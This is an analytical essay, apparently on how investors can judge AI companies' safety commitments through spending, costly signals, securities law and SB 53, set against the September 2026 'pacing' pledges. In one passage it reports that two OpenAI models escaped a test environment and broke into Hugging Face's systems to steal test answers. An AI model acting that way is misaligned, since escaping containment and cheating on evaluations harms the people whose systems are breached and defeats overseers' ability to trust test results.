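# Whether investors should judge AI companies' safety commitments by how they use capital or by what they say

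## The pledges, the money and the investors

A safety commitment is an AI company's public promise to do something, or refrain from doing something, to reduce harm from its models. The companies that build the most advanced models have made many such promises while raising and spending very large sums to build stronger models. To judge the promises, investors can look at what the companies say and at what they do, including where they spend money, how quickly they release new models, when they sell shares to the public and what their accounts show after that. The two kinds of evidence sometimes conflict, and people dispute which is more informative for investors.

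The dispute became pressing in September 2026, when leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, were planning stock market listings that might break records, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), though OpenAI had just postponed its listing. Anyone buying their shares would be paying for growth that the companies' chief executives now wanted to slow.

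### From the July statement to 12 September

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing the frontier means deliberately slowing how quickly the most advanced AI models become more capable. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was for the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that pacing would need.

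The AI workers who signed the open letter did not ask any company to slow down at that point, as Nolan noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. A tally that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) put the share of staff who signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google, based on LinkedIn headcounts. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. Endorsing it required little of them, since the work would fall to the government and the letter set no date for any slowdown.

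A security breach had alarmed many people in the industry shortly before. Two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

Amodei gave that breach as one of his two reasons when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. A group of AI agents with similar faults and greater abilities, he feared, might within six to twelve months take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

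1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. In practice they would have offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.
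2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, China's above all. Amodei thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Shared testing before release would be harder to agree, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves harder still.

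*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports how other AI executives responded later that day. At about 11 a.m., Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." He had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through.

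These endorsements differ in what they commit anyone to. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also expected the turn towards safety to carry a cost, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Musk and Hassabis, in the messages that Berkowitz quoted, approved of an argument but promised no particular action. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the pledges were an election-season ploy or an attempt to get regulation written in the companies' favour. Sacks opposes a slowdown, but his dare is a fair statement of one way to test a pledge, which is to ignore the wording and watch what the company does next.

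### What companies promise

Safety commitments come in several kinds, and they leave different traces for an investor to check.

Some pledges are promises to spend. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Such a promise includes a number, so it can be checked in principle, but only by someone with access to the company's internal records.

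A company that promises to test its models must examine them or let others do so. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 2026). The signatories accepted these standards voluntarily (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026).

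Promises to withhold usually appear in a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which tests, safeguards and release decisions a model's capabilities require. OpenAI's framework pledges to pause development of models that reach its top risk tier, "critical", until the company can build better controls. OpenAI would bear the cost of a pause, and it also decides whether one is required. After the Hugging Face breach, several outside experts thought that OpenAI's models might have reached the critical tier. Nolan wrote that, at the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had.

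OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers or work against them, is an example of a promise to disclose. Apollo's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), says that six of its staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz quoted these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

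Some promises to slow down depend on competitors doing the same. Amodei's second step implies that Anthropic would accept a limit on its pace if its competitors in democratic countries accepted it too. He argued that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This appeals to shareholders, but because the promise is conditional, Anthropic has to do little to keep it until its rivals agree to the limit.

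### Promises with conditions attached

Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and OpenAI's matching pledge are unconditional. They apply regardless of what anyone else does, so outsiders can start checking them straight away, and by November there were facts for debating how well each company had done. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced a pilot with four outside organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. At Anthropic, the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found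 most informative.

A conditional promise requires a company to act only if something else happens first, such as rivals acting, a government acting, or the company finding a certain danger in its own model. Until that condition is met, a company that means the promise will behave exactly like one that does not, and an investor cannot tell them apart by waiting. When reviewing a record of kept and broken pledges, it therefore matters to check first whether each pledge's condition was met.

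Conditional promises still have some value. A company may have good reason to refuse to slow down alone, if a less careful rival would take its place, but be willing to slow down if others do too. Meanwhile, investors can watch whether the company works to bring that about. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for a US antitrust waiver. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for such an exemption, or for legislation, before working on safety. Three days after the essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the leading companies were already working together on safety. Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026) put the start of that work several weeks earlier. Antitrust law is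 therefore an obstacle to some kinds of cooperation, particularly agreed limits on speed, but it does not excuse a company from every kind.

The slowdown pledges have two further problems. Amodei would slow by no more than the lead that US companies hold over Chinese ones. Nobody can measure that lead exactly, so the size of the promise is uncertain even if every rival signs up. The leaders also did not name a normal pace to measure a slowdown against, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken its pledge. Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast", and Berkowitz wondered whether the companies even agreed on what "slow" meant.

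### How the money works

Capital allocation is how a company raises money and divides it among uses such as computing, research, safety work, political spending and reserves. Computing usually takes the largest share at a frontier developer, and this spending appears in the company's accounts in two main ways.

When an AI company builds or buys its own data centres and chips, the cost is capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on assets that last for years. If it uses someone else's, it typically signs a compute commitment, a contract to buy or rent computing capacity in future years, and the supplier bears the capex. Comparing two developers by capex alone can therefore mislead, because one may own what the other rents. A compute commitment can also make it harder to keep a promise to slow down, because the company generally owes the money whether or not it trains its next model on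 schedule, and it will want revenue to cover the payments.

A private company can choose who sees its accounts. But before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, a US company must file a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The S-1 sets out the company's audited accounts, its main risks, who controls it and how it plans to use the money it raises. Investors can sue over serious falsehoods in the S-1, which they can rarely do over a chief executive's essay.

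Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law, which governs both, requires their directors to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the business affects, but it does not specify how much weight to give each. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over the balance. The legal form therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but puts rather little pressure on them to do so.

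### Who is asking, and what for

Investors want different things from a safety commitment. One who seeks only returns needs to know how it will affect revenue, costs and the chance of a disaster. A company that handles risk well may avoid interruptions like those of mid-2026, when Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and officials' concerns about GPT-5.6 forced OpenAI to delay that model's full release. But such an investor may also be content with an insincere commitment if it wins customers and calms regulators.

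For an investor with an ethical mandate, such as a church endowment or a pension fund with rules on what it may own, a broken safety promise matters even when the company profited from breaking it. Such an investor may be deciding whether to hold the shares at all.

A diversified fund owns a slice of most large companies, so it loses money when an AI developer causes harm elsewhere in the economy. Amodei put the possible damage from his hijacked-computer scenario at hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of that loss would fall on businesses other than the developer, so a diversified fund, unlike a shareholder who owns only the developer, could rationally want an AI company to slow down even if that lowered the company's share price.

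Large strategic backers are in a more complicated position. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and all three also sell computing to the companies they back. Google also competes with both Anthropic and OpenAI. These backers may learn things that no S-1 contains, and their contracts may let them apply pressure. But they also earn less from selling computing if the companies they back train fewer models.

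Any of these investors may want to predict a company's conduct or to change it, and the best evidence for one purpose may be poor evidence for the other. For prediction, an investor needs signs that correlate with later behaviour, whether or not anyone can alter them. A long compute contract may be a good sign of this kind and almost impossible to undo. An investor who wants to change the company's conduct needs leverage, such as a vote, a contract clause or money the company has not yet received. Even a doubtful public promise can help, because a shareholder can quote it to the board and ask when the company will fulfil it.

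There are three main views on what investors should rely on. The first is that they should trust costly actions most, because a company that does not mean its promises will be reluctant to pay to appear to keep them. The second is that they can trust statements too, provided that a false statement or broken promise brings consequences from courts, regulators, employees or customers. The third is that they should focus on who has the power to stop a release when stopping it would be expensive, rather than on statements or spending.

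## The case for judging companies by what they spend and forgo

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for favours in return. Yildirim reported that Amodei had wanted the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation between rivals. Sacks answered that the companies wanted antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel" and an official approval process to override product liability. He argued that the two companies are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). An investor who thinks like Sacks will give a pledge no credit until the company gives something up for it.

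Robert Armstrong had argued for similar scepticism, without accusing anyone of lying, in his *Financial Times* column of 30 April 2026, *AI companies are just companies*. He predicted that AI companies would maximise shareholders' returns up to the limits of the law, and that when this aim conflicts with a company's principles, "profit will win every time". He based this on the capital involved: the largest data-centre operators planned to invest more than $600 billion in AI that year, and OpenAI had just raised $122 billion in a single funding round. People who supply such sums want high returns, he argued, and will push out an executive who is too cautious. Armstrong was sure that Amodei meant what he said about steering AI away from harm, but also that the words were "just noise", since the incentives would be the same whatever Amodei believed.

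*Artificial Guarantees*, a list compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, compares what AI companies say with what they do. One entry pairs Anthropic's assurance that it would not advance the state of the art with its release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it advertised as raising the industry's bar. Another pairs the company's call for governments to create testing and auditing regimes with its lobbying against testing and auditing proposals in California. The list is one-sided, and several entries on OpenAI only compare Altman's statements with each other, which may show inconsistency but doesn't show what the company spends or forgoes.

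Some company leaders accept part of this reasoning. In another essay, Amodei said that Anthropic intended to back a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a policy framework on job losses with substantial funding. He called these "first steps to signal our seriousness". He evidently expected the money to make the proposals more believable, and economists have worked out when spending has that effect.

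### Why talk can be cheap

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender to anything. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how much such a message can convey. In their model, an informed sender writes to a receiver, who then chooses an action. In the standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver to act as though it were higher by a fixed amount. If that amount is small, the sender can credibly report a rough range, such as "low" or "high", but never the exact number. As the amount grows, the ranges become coarser. Once it reaches a quarter, the receiver can learn nothing from any message.

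Cheap talk can inform investors when the company wants nearly the same thing they do. Both would like to know which tests catch dangerous behaviour in a model, for instance, so the company has little reason to mislead shareholders about that. Its statements about whether it would delay a profitable model are less informative, because almost any company would like investors and regulators to think it careful, whether or not it is.

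The slowdown pledges of September 2026 may have cost Anthropic and OpenAI some revenue. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges unsettled some of the start-ups that buy from the two companies, and losing customers would be a real cost. But an insincere company that made the same pledge would risk losing the same customers, so an investor cannot tell from that cost alone whether a company is sincere.

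### When a cost carries information

In Michael Spence's 1973 account of the job market, employers cannot see directly how able an applicant is, but a degree can reveal it if able people find one easier to earn. If the higher pay graduates receive is worth the effort only to able people, a degree identifies them even if the course taught them nothing useful.

The same reasoning applies to a company that wants investors to believe in its safety commitments. Let B be the benefit of being believed, which might take the form of cheaper capital, lighter regulation or easier hiring. A sincere company will perform a costly act if the act costs it no more than B. An insincere company will decline if the act costs it more than B. An investor can tell the two apart when both conditions hold:

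cost to a sincere company ≤ B < cost to an insincere company

This is the separating condition. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) gives its second half in almost the same form: the weaker type of sender must lose at least as much by imitating the stronger type as it would gain from being mistaken for it.

The same safety measure has a lower net cost for a sincere company than for an insincere one, because the sincere company also values the added safety. In a hypothetical case, an extra round of safety testing costs any company $500 million in fees and lost sales. A sincere company values the safer model itself at $200 million, so its net cost is $300 million. An insincere company sees no value in the testing, so its net cost is the full $500 million. If being believed is worth $400 million, only the sincere company runs the tests. If a coming share sale raises that value to $600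 million, both companies run the tests, and investors can't use them to tell which company is sincere. In general, a safety measure with a fixed cost becomes weaker evidence of sincerity as a company's reputation becomes more valuable to it, which is likely to happen just before it sells shares to the public.

The condition can also fail when imitation becomes easier. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* analyses the use of AI tools to produce work by which people are judged. At some prices, the weaker type uses the tools while the stronger type, who would save less by using them, does not. The stronger type's cost advantage shrinks, and both may end up sending the same signal. Long safety reports look vulnerable to this, because when models can draft most of a report, its length and polish are poor evidence of how much work the company put into testing.

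### Sinking costs and tying hands

A company can make a commitment credible by spending money now or by exposing itself to a penalty later. The political scientist James Fearon drew this distinction in 1997 when he studied how states show that a threat is serious. A state sinks costs when it immediately spends money that it cannot recover whatever it does next. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for abandoning. If it keeps the promise, it suffers no penalty. Mobilising troops does some of both, since it costs money immediately and also changes how well the state would do in a war.

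Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, applied the distinction to AI by asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk costs did badly in their analysis. A restrained state and an aggressive one both want their adversaries' trust, but the aggressive one gains more from it, because it also gains the chance to dominate them later. It will therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained state would incur, wait, and then do as it likes. In the terms used above, B is larger for the insincere party, so the separating condition fails.

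Tying hands is better suited to the problem because the penalty falls only on a state that breaks its word. That penalty must still exceed what the state would gain by breaking it, and Patell and Guest doubted that reputational damage alone would be enough. They added that intentions can change. Officials leave, and those who stay may want different things once they have more power.

These arguments are about states. A company is more likely than a state with overwhelming military power to be penalized for breaking a promise, because it answers to courts and needs customers. But the argument about sunk costs applies fairly well to companies, since one that expects to win an enormous market by being trusted can treat a large safety laboratory as a marketing expense. The argument about changing intentions also applies, because a costly act by one chief executive is weak evidence of what the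 next one will do, or what a board that answers to new shareholders will do.

Two further kinds of cost lie between these. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. The sender bears reducible costs at the start but can earn some of them back. Patell and Guest thought reducible costs among the more promising signals and discussed an escrow, in which a state deposits assets and forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. An AI company could similarly deposit money and forfeit it if an outside evaluator found that it had released a model without the promised tests.

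In a 2023 brief on costly signals in AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave examples of all four kinds. Public commitments to test models tie a developer's hands, investment in testing facilities is a sunk cost, continuing verification is an instalment cost, and investment in more interpretable models is a reducible cost. CSET counted statements as costly signals if backing down would harm the speaker, so even on this theory, what a company says can be informative.

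### How far one piece of evidence should move an investor

Real acts seldom satisfy the separating condition perfectly, because some insincere companies will spend or forgo the money and some sincere ones will not. Investors can still use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on such evidence. The size of the update depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the company is sincere divided by its probability if it is not.

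Suppose an investor starts out 40% confident that a company is sincere. The company then publishes a safety statement of a sort that 95% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would publish. The investor's new confidence is

(0.40 × 0.95) ÷ (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.38 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 41%.

Suppose instead that the company takes a costly step that 60% of sincere companies and 30% of insincere ones would take. The new confidence is

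(0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.30) = 0.24 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 57%.

All these percentages are illustrative; nobody has measured them. The table also shows what the investor should conclude if the company does not make the statement or take the step.

| What the investor sees | If sincere | If insincere | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company makes the statement | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 41% |
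| Company does not make it | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 25% |
| Company takes the costly step | 60% | 30% | 2.00 | 57% |
| Company does not take it | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | 28% |

The costly step is much better evidence than the statement, as Sacks and Armstrong would expect, but it leaves the investor only slightly more than 50% confident. To pass 90%, the investor would need to see four such steps or 49 such statements, all independent of one another, and statements from one press office are hardly independent.

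In the second row, a statement that nearly every company makes barely changes the investor's confidence when a company makes it, but its absence cuts that confidence from 40% to 25%. Refusing to sign a pledge that every rival has signed may therefore be more informative than signing it, and an investor who ignores all talk would miss this.

### Wealth, secrecy and mixed motives

An act can have a likelihood ratio of 2 or more only if its cost depends on a company's sincerity and not just on its wealth. A billion dollars for safety research would ruin a small start-up, but it is less than 1% of what OpenAI raised in that one funding round. An investor who ranks companies by safety budget will mostly be ranking them by wealth. Delaying a product is a somewhat better measure, because a large company loses more sales with each month of delay.

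Investors also have to be able to see what a company does. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sacks would count that kind of sacrifice. But the evidence for the pause is Altman's own remark, and without its length or an estimate of its cost, investors have to treat it much like any other statement. Outsiders also usually cannot trace a company's internal spending from the budget to the work.

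A withheld release is easier to see. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic judged a broad release irresponsible because the model was so capable at hacking. It gave access to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences first.

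Even a decision this visible may have more than one motive. A company that cared little about safety might also hold back such a model because it feared lawsuits or lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, and it might welcome the publicity. Whether or not Anthropic had these motives, they make insincere companies more likely to do the same, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

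This problem is acute for joint slowdowns. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, argued that the American giants want to stop competing with one another and to be protected from Chinese competitors, and that fear of superintelligence gave them a story they could use to get both. If he is right, a coordinated slowdown could leave an insincere company better off, since it would save on training while its rivals stood still. If a company slowed down alone, its rivals could keep advancing. That is the best argument for Sacks's version of the test, in which the companies get nothing in return. OpenAI's postponed listing is similarly ambiguous, because a company may delay a share sale out of caution about its models or about the market.

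### The objection from competition

Even a sincere company might fail a test that required it to slow down alone because, as the July statement noted, it faces competition. Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all developers slow down, but any developer that does so alone risks losing.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of such a race, in which two teams compete for a large prize. A team that takes safety precautions pays for them and advances at speed 1. A team that skips them pays nothing and advances at a higher speed, s, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. When the race is short, the outcome depends on s and the probability of that disaster. If the probability is above 1 − 1/(3s), teams learn to take precautions without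 outside pressure. If it is below 1 − 1/s, skipping precautions is better even for the group. In between, everyone would do better if all took precautions, but teams copy whoever is most successful and end up skipping them.

If skipping precautions makes a team one and a half times as fast, the middle zone runs from a disaster probability of about 33% to about 78%. Across this wide range, a team's failure to take precautions on its own reveals little about what it would prefer. In the model, a disaster destroys only the careless team's own gains. Including harm to everyone else would make safe development more valuable to society without giving either team a stronger reason to choose it.

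The Bayesian example can account for this objection. Suppose that 95% of sincere companies and 98% of insincere ones would refuse to pause alone. A refusal would then lower the investor's confidence that a company is sincere from 40% to about 39%, while a pause would raise it to 62.5%. On these made-up figures, an investor would learn a lot from a company accepting Sacks's dare but very little from a refusal.

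Anthropic made a version of the objection in February 2026, when it removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones went ahead. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was unpersuaded and described the company, in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, as dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

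Defenders of the costly-action view can reply, in part, that competition excuses only acts that would give rivals the lead. It gives a company much less reason to keep outside evaluators away or to oppose a law that would bind its rivals equally. ControlAI's entries on lobbying are therefore stronger evidence than its complaint about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although a company may support regulation in general and still have honest objections to a particular bill. Competition is also a weaker excuse for a company with a clear lead, which can give up some of it without falling behind, than for one level with its nearest rival.

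Armstrong's column suggests a blunter answer. He granted that Amodei was sincere and still expected profit to win. For an investor who wants to predict what a company will release and when, it makes no difference whether the company races because it never meant its promise or because it felt it had no choice. The objection from competition doesn't make the original promise more reliable, but it does defend the company's character, which matters to a church endowment deciding whether the company deserves its money. Sincerity also matters to anyone hoping to change the outcome, because a sincere company in a race would respond to a rule that bound everyone, while an insincere one would look for a way around it.

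### Signals that nobody asked for

Most of the evidence so far consists of acts that a company knows others will judge. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) argued for looking more widely, because anything a company visibly does can carry information about it, and the company cannot choose which acts do. She distinguished requested commitments from "natural" signals, which organisations give off while "just going about their business". Once people ask for commitments, every company wants the credit for making them without the expense of following through. Even if a set of ethical principles honestly reflects what its writers intend, it may be useless for predicting what their company will do.

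Rosenstock used examples from biology. Some gazelles leap high when they see a predator, which only an agile gazelle can do well. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs have evolved the same colours. She treated "hard to fake" and "costly to send" as two ways of describing the same protection against impostors.

Natural signals have an advantage that the separating condition does not cover. A company that signs a compute commitment or advertises for staff is usually not trying to look sincere, so the benefit of being believed hardly affects its decision. An investor might learn something from which teams a company expands when money is short, or from what its lobbyists say about a bill that few people are following. Rosenstock's argument is theoretical, and she did not test whether such signals predict conduct better than commitments do. She also noted that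 anyone relying on natural signals is limited to those the company happens to produce.

Indicators also become less reliable once companies know investors use them. Rosenstock cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Her example was a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras. If a large fund announced that it would buy shares only in AI companies with a tenth of their staff in safety roles, some companies would probably meet the target by changing job titles. Published scorecards such as the AI Safety Index run the same risk. Investors can reduce it by using varied indicators and not announcing them in advance. But a company cannot respond to a standard it does not know about, so keeping the indicators private may help an investor predict the company's conduct but will not improve it.

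## The case for taking statements seriously

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training, and critics could object because the pledge had been exact. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version of the company's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined levels of capability and required Anthropic to pause if it lacked the safeguards specified for each level. If the company had only promised to be careful, nobody could have shown that it had changed anything. An investor who watches only conduct has the same difficulty, because a month's delay or a new testing team means little unless the investor knows what the company had said it would do.

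A company can rewrite its own standard, but the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a changelog that goes back to September 2023, so anyone can look up the amendments.

Public promises also affect who joins a company and what those people later say about it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning models with human intentions, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (State of AI, 2026) observes that people recruited by a laboratory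 because they take the risk of extinction seriously will sometimes act on that concern.

Customers can turn a promise into a contract term. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice when promised protections materially change and, where feasible, for the option to end the contract. Shareholders and regulators can use the law, which treats a company's statements very differently depending on how exact they are and where the company published them.

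### Suing over an S-1

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to avoid misleading them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they usually do not need to have read the document. Once they prove a material misstatement, the company has very few defences. Its directors, the officers who signed the document and the banks that underwrote the sale are also liable unless they show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the text, which gives them a strong reason to check it beforehand.

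Suppose an investor buys at an offering price of $100 and sells at $70 after the truth comes out. The claim starts at $30, but if the company proves that $20 of the fall came from a general decline in technology shares, the investor recovers $10. Buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement, which becomes hard once insiders' unregistered shares trade alongside registered ones.

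Section 11 has two important gaps for safety commitments. Courts judge the S-1 by what was true when it took effect, so if Anthropic accurately describes a testing practice and abandons it a year later, the description does not become false. Investors can also recover only for a fall in the share price, so if a company misdescribes its safety practices and the shares go up anyway, a church endowment that cares about the deception itself recovers nothing.

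In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that protects companies from private suits over forecasts and plans. It applies if the company attaches meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so a plan for future safety testing is riskier for a company to include in its IPO filing, the S-1, than in an annual report two years later. The exclusion helps investors less than it appears to, because courts had already developed the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which specific warnings next to a forecast can defeat a claim even in an IPO.

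### Vague assurances and opinions

Judges dismiss many claims because the statement was puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out a suit against a health insurer because it found the company's assurances about its commitment to integrity and legal compliance too generic. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the founders' letter to shareholders, which describes Anthropic as "a deeply values-driven organization". A court would very likely treat that description as puffery too.

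Safety claims can pass that test when a company backs them with specifics. Massey Energy, an American coal company, had advertised its concern for safety and published accident rates before an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010. Shareholders sued for fraud, alleging that the rates were false, whereas Cigna's shareholders had only assurances to dispute. In 2012 a federal court in West Virginia refused to dismiss the Massey case, and the company's new owner later settled for $265 million.

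Companies can also phrase a claim as a belief. The Supreme Court addressed such statements in *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case about a pharmacy company that wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still win if the company did not hold the opinion, if the sentence contained a false fact, or if the opinion was misleading because the company left out facts about its basis. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

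In the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic wrote that it believed building trustworthy AI was a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Because Anthropic stated this as a belief, an investor could not win a lawsuit merely by showing that the market had failed to reward it. The investor would need something like an internal analysis that contradicted the belief, and Anthropic made even that argument harder by stating in the same draft that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

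### SB 53 and the Federal Trade Commission

Section 11 does not apply to OpenAI, which has sold no shares to the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to both companies and to their statements wherever they are made. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

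The law prohibits the developers it covers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

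The larger developers must also publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The law also protects safety staff who report dangers or breaches to the authorities.

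SB 53 fills one of the gaps in Section 11, because a company that stops following its framework breaks the law even if every word was true when published. The penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can seek them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which means Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

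A developer can also choose which promises go into the framework that the law enforces. Anthropic's transparency page lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. Breaking the voluntary policy does not automatically breach SB 53, though lying about having followed it could. An investor who wants to know which promises have legal force should read the Frontier Compliance Framework.

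The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims without proving intent. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

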